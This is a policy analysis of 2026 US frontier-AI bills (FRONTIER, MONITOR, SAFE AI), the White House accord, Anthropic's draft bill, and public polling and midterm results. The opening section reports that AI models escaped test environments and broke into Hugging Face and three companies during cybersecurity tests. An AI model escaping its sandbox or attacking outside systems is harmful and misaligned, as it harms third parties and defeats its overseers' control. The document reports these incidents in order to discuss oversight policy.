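Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems, but it did not know who. Five days later OpenAI took responsibility and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test that led to the break-in, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

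In both cases the models did their damage during testing, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them. The Hugging Face case also showed that a victim might find an intrusion before the developer admitted it. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the OpenAI escape when she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act two days after the company's announcement. She called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

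The break-ins did not prompt the bill. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that this draft, unlike the state laws, already required developers to report incidents that had hurt nobody. The FRONTIER Act's power to halt a model in an emergency was new, but the drafters probably wrote that part before OpenAI's announcement, since their text is dated July 22, the morning after it.

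The effect was clearer in September. WLRN reported that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited Hugging Face when they announced a bill on controlling AI agents. By then, three senior senators were discussing a power to block unsafe models, which was not in the June draft.

### Three tiers of developer

The Great American AI Act was so broad that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, according to Saxena. Its sponsors split it up, and the rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it.

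| Tier | Which companies | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; confidential reports on risks from internal use |
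| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

The spending test covers companies that the state laws would regulate lightly. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on AI over three years and earns $60 million. California would exempt it from publishing a safety framework because its yearly revenue is far below $500 million, but the federal bill would classify it as "large". A developer that spent the same amount and sold nothing would still fall outside the middle tier. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend the bill to a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

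Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident after it had good reason to believe one had happened. If the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The wide definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The bill does not define "loss of control", so on a natural reading every model that breaks out of its test environment would trigger a report.

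The fines are also much larger than the states'. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so one that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million. But the report itself requires about as little information as California's, unless officials require more by regulation.

The sponsors dropped a protection for whistleblowers. The contents page of the Office of Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists a section against retaliation toward AI whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act has no such section. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could still report an incident confidentially, but the bill wouldn't protect employees if their employer found out.

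### A license for the evaluator

The bill's most unusual idea is to leave models unlicensed and license the people who judge them. It calls these evaluators independent verification organizations, and the system would work like this:

1. An organization applies to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It describes its benchmarks, its methods and its staff, and shows that it is independent of the AI industry.
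2. Each very large developer hires a licensed organization and gives it unredacted records, staff and systems on request.
3. At least every six months the evaluator sends a report to the company and the under secretary at the same time.
4. The company has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the evaluator then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. The company publishes a redacted version of the report. Officials can ask for a review of the redactions.
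6. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

This is an independent evaluation, much closer to the Massachusetts bill than to the Illinois audit. The evaluator has to decide whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

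That standard could turn out to be a loose one. If an evaluator expected a model to produce $200 billion in benefits and put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 5%, the expected harm would be $50 billion and the model would pass easily. (These numbers are invented, but an evaluator would have to supply real ones, and nobody knows how to estimate them well.)

The rules on losing a license are more promising. An evaluator that approved a model would lose its license if the model turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and seen the company ignore it. Auditors usually have a reason to please the client who pays them, but these rules would also give them a reason to record every concern. The threat of losing the license would have to be the main check on evaluators, though, because the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

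A damning report would not by itself stop a release. The commerce secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and issue an emergency order. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court.

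Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process. Trahan had complained in June, when officials were deciding who could use new models, that there was "No law. No process. No oversight", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The bill answers part of that complaint. An official could still avoid the hearing by citing another ground, such as espionage, and using export controls again.

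### What the preemption clause cost

Critics attacked the June draft for overriding the states, and hardly any of them said it asked too much of developers on safety. Its first title would have preempted state laws on how companies build AI models. The preemption would have lasted three years, or longer if Congress renewed it, and would have covered California's law on disclosing training data and parts of its law on labeling AI content.

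On June 16, a group of 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against this freeze. They predicted that technology companies would use it in court to get state laws struck down (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) said the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the draft, though he praised its focus on catastrophic risk.

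The clearest case is Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. In Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*, he judged the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but worse than nothing as written because of its preemption clause. The sponsors then narrowed that clause to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Bullock called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. He still wanted changes, but his support after the amendment suggests that his objection to preemption was sincere.

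Trahan's office quoted people from nine organizations in support of the July bill, including Encode AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and AVERI, an institute that wants audits for every frontier developer. None of the nine was an AI developer, though this doesn't show that developers opposed the bill. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo told a conference that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party auditing. But companies that badly wanted this bill would presumably have been glad to be quoted.

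The narrower clause prohibited "new substantive obligations", which might spare existing laws, but according to Trahan's own summary it was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. AVERI worried that the state laws could stop applying before the federal requirements took effect, leaving a period with neither. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and the deadline for hiring an evaluator would be counted only from the date officials licensed the first one.

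On November 19 Trahan went further and announced that the bill would leave stronger state laws in force, an approach known as floor preemption. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking. He may be waiting for the final text, but one of his reasons for the bill in July was to set a single national standard, and floor preemption would let states keep stricter ones.

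It also gives up what trade groups most wanted from Congress. CCIA estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that nearly all of this was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, was more flexible on December 1. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He wanted a harmonized national approach, which a federal floor would not provide if states could add stricter rules.

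### Objections on the Senate floor

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the terms from a Reuters report that cited aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, subject to court challenge, and federal law would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

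These terms would have seemed extraordinary in 2024, when companies fought SB 1047, a bill that included a duty of care but no veto. But the negotiators had published no text, and the House was about to leave Washington until after the midterm elections.

In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up testing before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. On September 29, he asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill giving the government access to frontier models 45 days before release. Cruz objected, which was enough to block the request.

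Giving officials access for 45 days need not delay a release by 45 days, because a company could hand over a nearly finished model and keep working on the product while they tested it. But if the company changed the model late, officials would have tested a different version from the one it sells, or would have to start again. The June executive order had provided for up to 30 days of access, by agreement.

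Cruz's objection is weaker evidence of his views on pre-release testing than it seems. He was helping to write a bill that could go further than Warner's, and as a committee chairman he had his own reasons to stop a colleague from passing a rival measure on his subject. His draft would also have given industry preemption in return.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a "kill switch" bill by objecting to it. The House version, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require AI companies to have a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). President Trump, also a Republican, had endorsed an AI kill switch in April.

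Two senators were therefore enough to stop both bills, and no developer had to oppose either one in public. Companies' letters contain little resistance to the bills, even though both failed.

### The accord

On the day of Cruz's objection, Trump signed an agreement with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Tam's *United States* gives its name as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for four layers of control over advanced AI, all of them voluntary, though Trump described it as "morally binding". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that it relies largely on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and that it does not rule out later regulation.

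Meta signed the accord, although it had refused to sign any part of the EU's code of practice. A company that breaks the accord faces Trump's displeasure, which after June might worry it more than a European fine but is much harder to predict.

The administration's support for outside auditors was surprising. In February the White House had told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's Utah bill on frontier AI, which it called "unfixable". The bill called for safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. On September 14, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower development and won agreement from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "hoax". He also mocked industry leaders for requesting rules that could bankrupt them. Two weeks later he signed a document that goes further on audits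 than the Utah bill did.

The break-ins had made it hard to argue that companies always knew what their models were doing. The June episode had shown how little the government could do by itself, and private auditors would bring expertise that officials didn't have to hire. Bloomberg had reported in July that the administration was already considering a watchdog like FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers on the government's behalf.

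The accord's voluntary form probably mattered as much as any of this. Officials had objected to binding rules, and the agreement to hire auditors was not binding. It let Trump respond to the alarm while still telling the industry to practice "self-policing". It may also have taken some pressure off Congress the same day Warner was asking for a law. Senator Adam Schiff objected on October 8 that there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. His second point is stronger, because a company that sincerely wants to keep its promise may still drop it if a rival gains months by cheating.

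On December 3 the White House's SI Force set deadlines for the accord. Frontier developers have four weeks, until December 31, to hire external safety auditors, and other deadlines follow in January. In the spring, trade groups had told Illinois that there were too few auditors even for a 2028 start. Either the companies can find auditors faster than their trade groups believed, or the first audits will not be very thorough, or both. Because the audits are voluntary, the parties can decide how thorough to make them.

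### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates, who were used to the company's support, disliked it. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was.

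According to The Next Web, the draft differed from the FRONTIER Act mainly in that it would not require evaluators to have a license and would make the government prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary block a model first and defend the order afterwards. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of this provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

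The objection about evaluators seems right. If evaluators have no license that can be revoked, they would risk little by being lenient, and a company could look for a lenient one.

The court requirement is harder to assess. Courts can act within hours when they have to, and officials had shut down two of Anthropic's products with a letter and no hearing. Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable safeguard against that. The FRONTIER Act also requires *imminent* catastrophe, so the two texts differ mostly on who decides first. Hashim has a point about existing law, though. If Anthropic's bill replaced powers like the one officials used in June, the government would have less authority than it has now.

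In June, Anthropic had publicly proposed that the government be able to block a model that failed its tests. A model can fail a test of its safeguards without any catastrophe being imminent, so the power the company was asking Congress for by October was much narrower.

More charitably, the draft may have asked only for what a Republican Congress would pass and a president hostile to regulation would sign. Hashim worried that a weak law would then block stronger ones.

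Six weeks later Anthropic's position had moved again. On November 30 Amodei published an outline for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarizes. He proposed:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent tests, with government authority to block models that officials consider unsafe;
- evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access";
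- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further.

This outline is far stricter than the October draft. The election and the criticism both came in between, and it's impossible to tell which influenced him. An outline also commits him to less than a bill would, because nobody can yet check its definitions. Amodei did report one real sacrifice, saying that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI outright, replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

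### Three bills in December

By December 4 Congress had three serious proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wrote the draft. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

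| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Release of an advanced model | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Only with approval | Must meet government standards; commerce secretary can block it |
| Republican sponsor | None formally | None | Celeste Maloy |

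MONITOR is the first of these bills to propose a full licensing system, three and a half years after Altman asked the Senate for one. Hashim and colleagues see it as writing into law what the administration already does informally. That would not necessarily mean stricter control for a developer used to informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 Sol. Schiff had been moving in this direction since at least September, when he praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" within AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

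SAFE AI reaches furthest into a company's work, since government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The tests alone might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, but an on-site evaluator might have asked why the safeguards were off. The draft would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, as happened in that break-in.

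It goes beyond every earlier bill by letting CAISI limit the pace of development. The center could require a company to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into them. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. No other measure in these bills so directly affects what the companies are competing over.

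Its sponsors describe it more modestly. Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" and leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The White House had helped to stop a milder bill in Utah ten months earlier.

The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators would not arrive until mid-2028.

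Anthropic had come close to endorsing the main parts of SAFE AI before the draft appeared, since Amodei's outline includes evaluators inside companies, a government power to block models and limits on how fast AI improves itself. His list, as Common Dreams reports it, does not include liability, the issue that most bitterly divided companies from SB 1047's supporters. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", which is compatible with any of the three bills but does not commit the company to supporting one. OpenAI's June plan would have denied CAISI a veto, whereas all three bills would give the government one.

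Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but they won't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by themselves. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back.

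## Public opinion on each measure and the 2026 elections

Large majorities of Americans support almost every kind of AI oversight that pollsters have asked about, including the measures that companies fight hardest. Support falls only a little, and not consistently, as the measures become more intrusive. The exception is a halt to development, which most people support only when the alternative is no regulation. AI was a prominent issue in the November 2026 elections, but candidates argued mostly about data centers.

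### Support for each measure

The best way to compare measures is to ask the same people about several. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked the same people about three measures: public disclosure of test results, independent review before release, and a federal power to block a release. Verasight sponsored the survey itself.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation also asked about three measures, after showing people the best arguments on each side, and summarized the results in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The questions covered AI that makes decisions in fields such as hiring and health care, so the results are only indirect evidence of opinion on frontier models.

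Other polls come from groups with a stronger interest in the answer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested many wordings on likely voters, and Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a survey for an advocacy group. The AI Policy Institute asked the question closest to licensing in a February 2025 poll for Transformer, which reported the results in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The most recent figures on a halt to development are in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

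The table runs roughly from the least to the most intrusive measure. Quotation marks show the pollsters' own words.

| Measure | Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" | Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | 89% for, 11% against |
| Companies tell the government, if asked, how they trained a decision-making AI | Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 adults, July–August 2025 | 74% for |
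| Government audits of decision-making AI already in use, with compulsory repairs | Program for Public Consultation | Same | 78% for |
| Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | 89% for, 11% against |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | 71% for, 13% against |
| A government test that decision-making AI must pass before use | Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 adults, July–August 2025 | 79% for |
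| Companies "required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public" | Demand Progress | 2,000 adults, October 2025 | 76% yes, 12% no |
| Federal power to block the release of a system found to pose a risk | Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | 80% for |
| Safety rules plus approval from a government board before deployment | Transformer | US public, February 2025 | 73% for; 7% chose no regulation |
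| "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, September 2026 | 30%, from four options |

Figures from different polls aren't comparable, because some offered a "not sure" answer and others did not. Within Verasight's poll, the power to block a release drew nine percentage points less support than independent review. The question's wording may have kept this gap small, since few people would want to release a system already "found to pose a risk".

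In the Maryland survey, by contrast, the most intrusive of the three measures, a compulsory government test before use, was slightly more popular than disclosure to the government. The AI Policy Institute found 71% support for mandatory testing before release, 65% for "a formal pre-release review process" and 59% for federal national-security testing. These proposals overlap so much that the 12-point spread probably reflects the wording of the questions more than how much each proposal would demand of a developer.

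The polling evidence on licensing is limited. The question in Transformer's poll combined approval by a board with safety and security standards, and the alternative put all responsibility on users. Respondents who wanted the standards but disliked the board had no option that matched their view. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a lighter touch, and they preferred the review by 68% to 20%. This question isolates licensing better, but it leaves unclear whether officials could refuse approval.

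None of these polls included a question about incident reporting, the measure companies have resisted least, or about a private compliance audit like the one in Illinois. The polls therefore can't show whether the public shares OpenAI's preference for such an audit over an independent evaluation.

A halt is the one measure where a milder alternative makes a large difference. When the AI Policy Institute offered a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's or no regulation, the ban won by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, the ban lost by 66% to 21%. The Quinnipiac poll offered four options: 30% wanted to stop, 47% wanted to slow down, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up. (The last two figures come from Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report on the poll.)

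The older *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found more support for a halt, with 41% of 1,477 respondents agreeing that powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". But the question allowed only a yes or no answer, and the respondents were apparently the study's Republican participants, not a cross-section of the country. They rated Republicans 5.4 out of 7 on average and Democrats 2.45.

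People therefore approve of strict measures when asked about each alone but tend to choose a moderate one when offered several. No pollster seems to have made people choose between incident reports, yearly audits and a license. If the pattern holds for these less drastic measures too, such a poll might find much less support for the license than the table suggests.

### What experiments add

A conjoint experiment comes closer to making people choose, because respondents compare two invented policies. The policies' features vary at random, which lets researchers measure how much each feature changes the choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The policies emphasized either safety or innovation, relied on either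 government or companies, and were either national or international. They applied to AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

Emphasizing safety rather than innovation raised a policy's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Americans preferred safety and government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

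The small effect of government authority is a reason to read the polls cautiously. When the AI Policy Institute asked directly, voters preferred government-led to company-led safety standards by 62% to 24%. In the experiment, where people weighed several features together, a policy that relied on companies still won almost half the time. Part of the gap comes from pooling seven countries, since Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. A direct question also draws attention to a feature people might otherwise care little about.

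Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary whether a policy used reporting, audits or licensing, and no published experiment appears to distinguish between them. The nearest evidence comes from other fields, such as public health. In 2013, Stephanie Diepeveen and colleagues reviewed 200 studies of attitudes to government measures on smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise, and found that people generally favored the less intrusive ones.

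The comparison with health policy is imperfect, because a smoking ban restricts many of the people answering the survey, while a license for frontier models would restrict about five companies. The same review found more support among people who did not engage in the targeted behavior. Almost nobody who answers polls on AI oversight would have to apply for a license, which could explain why support falls so little as the oversight becomes stricter.

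### How firm is the support?

Support for oversight might shrink if people had to accept drawbacks. The Quinnipiac poll mentioned one, slower development, and 86% still wanted companies to meet independent safety standards. But slower development is hardly a drawback to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. In early 2026, the nonprofit Fathom surveyed 2,036 people, testing principles for governing AI against several trade-offs, such as higher taxpayer spending and more liability for companies. Fathom reports that support for the public's top priorities holds up when the trade-offs are explicit, while the headline of Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) emphasizes the resistance.

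Pollsters don't seem to have tested whether support for model oversight falls when people are told of a drawback, such as paying more for a chatbot or waiting 45 days for a better one. They have done this for data centers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% at $50.

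The argument that rules would help China has not turned majorities against oversight. In an April 2026 survey, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. On those terms, more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. A December 2025 Fox News poll found that 80% preferred careful development and 20% preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, although the word "careful" is easy to agree with. Even so, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought staying ahead of China was important.

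Party loyalty could be a bigger threat to public support. So far, Democrats and Republicans give similar answers to questions about particular measures. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review before release, but respondents were not told which party was proposing it. In Ma and Miles (2025), a pair of experiments on a trade agreement, people became significantly less supportive when they learned that their own party opposed the deal or that the other party supported it.

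Attitudes to AI show some sign of the same effect. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports daily surveys in which Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. The paper suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party controls it. If so, opinions on oversight could also divide once voters associate the bills with one party. That would become more likely if Lori Trahan advanced her revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes.

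Public support for a government veto over risky AI systems may be less reliable in a real dispute than it looks in a general question. In Verasight's poll of June 18 and 19, 2026, 80% would let the federal government block a risky system, but only 49% said the government should have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety. Another 16% would leave the decision to the company, and 35% weren't sure. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline at the time, and Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge "the model". Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% didn't know enough to answer.

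Researchers disagree about whether people's trust in government is linked to their support for regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link. A 2023 US survey of 1,099 people, analyzed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), found more support for restrictions among people who trusted the government.

Sponsors can also choose which results to publicize. Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, reports in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls, that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead. In the December Fox News poll, voters divided almost evenly among the industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). These results could all be accurate, since people can trust states more and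 still want the federal government to lead. But the memo alone makes public opinion look much clearer than the evidence supports.

Some surveys also make one side easier to like. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. This comparison can't separate voters' opinions of the arguments from their opinions of the speakers. As with the rival polls on SB 1047, the result was roughly what the sponsor would have wanted.

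Still, the general result also holds in polling not sponsored by advocacy groups. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,002 registered voters, conducted by a Democratic and a Republican firm, in which 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Sponsors and wording mostly affect the size of the majority and which measure seems most popular.

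### Opinion in autumn 2026

Two national polls took place in the last week of September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in and just before President Trump's accord with technology executives. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. AP-NORC drew its sample at random from a national panel, so its figures are more reliable than those of the AI Policy Institute and the Program for Public Consultation, which used panels that people volunteer to join.

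About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Neither party had an advantage on the issue. Labow reports that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

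The Quinnipiac poll found even more concern, with 77% wanting companies to stop or slow down. Wording probably explains some of the difference, because Quinnipiac's question included a reason for slowing down (evaluating the safety of powerful systems) and AP-NORC's did not. Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which may be why industry endorsements have little influence. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought the rules AI companies proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

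### Data centers and models

People who oppose data centers do not necessarily support model oversight. Quinnipiac found that 72% would oppose a data center in their community, up from 65% in March. People object to data centers partly because of electricity prices and local effects, which safety tests would not address.

The AI Policy Institute tried to measure how much the two views overlap. When the choice was between a local data center with no AI rules and no data center, 57% chose to ban it and 21% chose to allow it. When the data center came with AI guardrails, 38% chose to ban it and 47% chose to allow it. Taken literally, these results mean that about a third of the opposition was due to the lack of AI rules. That estimate is probably too high, because the guardrails included worker retraining and other job protections as well as safety requirements.

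Politicians also treat data centers differently from AI safety and regulation. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were far apart on data centers (3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats) but close on safety and regulation, so a vote for a Democrat who opposed data centers was not much of a vote for stricter model oversight.

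### The midterms

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But Lau and colleagues describe the question as covering both AI and data centers, as does Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If so, the 56% total can't show how many voters were thinking about AI models. The economy, high costs and corruption ranked higher among voters' concerns.

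The clearest evidence of public opinion came from local ballots, where voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. Elections for office are harder to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But in Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, lost even though he had already announced a halt to new permits. His opponent said he didn't mean it. Some voters may have agreed with her, but they may also have voted on other issues.

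Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. This doesn't show that they lost because of their views on AI. It was a bad year for Republicans in general, and Newsweek does not say what proportion of the House Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. If it was also about 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

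### Campaign money

AI companies and investors have put unusually large sums into these elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, with more than $100 million. It favors a single national framework over state AI laws. Its best-known opponent is Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026.

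In November 2025, Leading the Future named as its first target Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. TechCrunch reported the following February that the group had spent $1.1 million against him, while a committee linked to Public First Action was spending $450,000 to help him. Some of the ads against Bores attacked him for his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for US immigration authorities. Their sponsors evidently didn't expect Manhattan Democrats to turn against him for wanting AI companies to publish safety plans. One Democratic primary couldn't show what the country thinks of the RAISE Act, especially when some of the ads were about immigration.

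Industry money could also become a campaign issue. Newsweek reported that Senator Darlene Graham of South Carolina, a Republican, received $4.5 million from AI interests and lost to Annie Andrews, whose ads called Graham "Data Center Darline". The money gave Andrews a way to connect AI with corruption. But candidates often attract large donations because their races are close, so losses by well-funded candidates are weak evidence of the money's effect.

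Campaign spending can influence legislators even if it doesn't sway any voters, an effect that exit polls wouldn't show. A legislator who sees what happened to Bores might decide that an AI bill isn't worth facing a seven-figure campaign against them, or, after November, that they could survive one.

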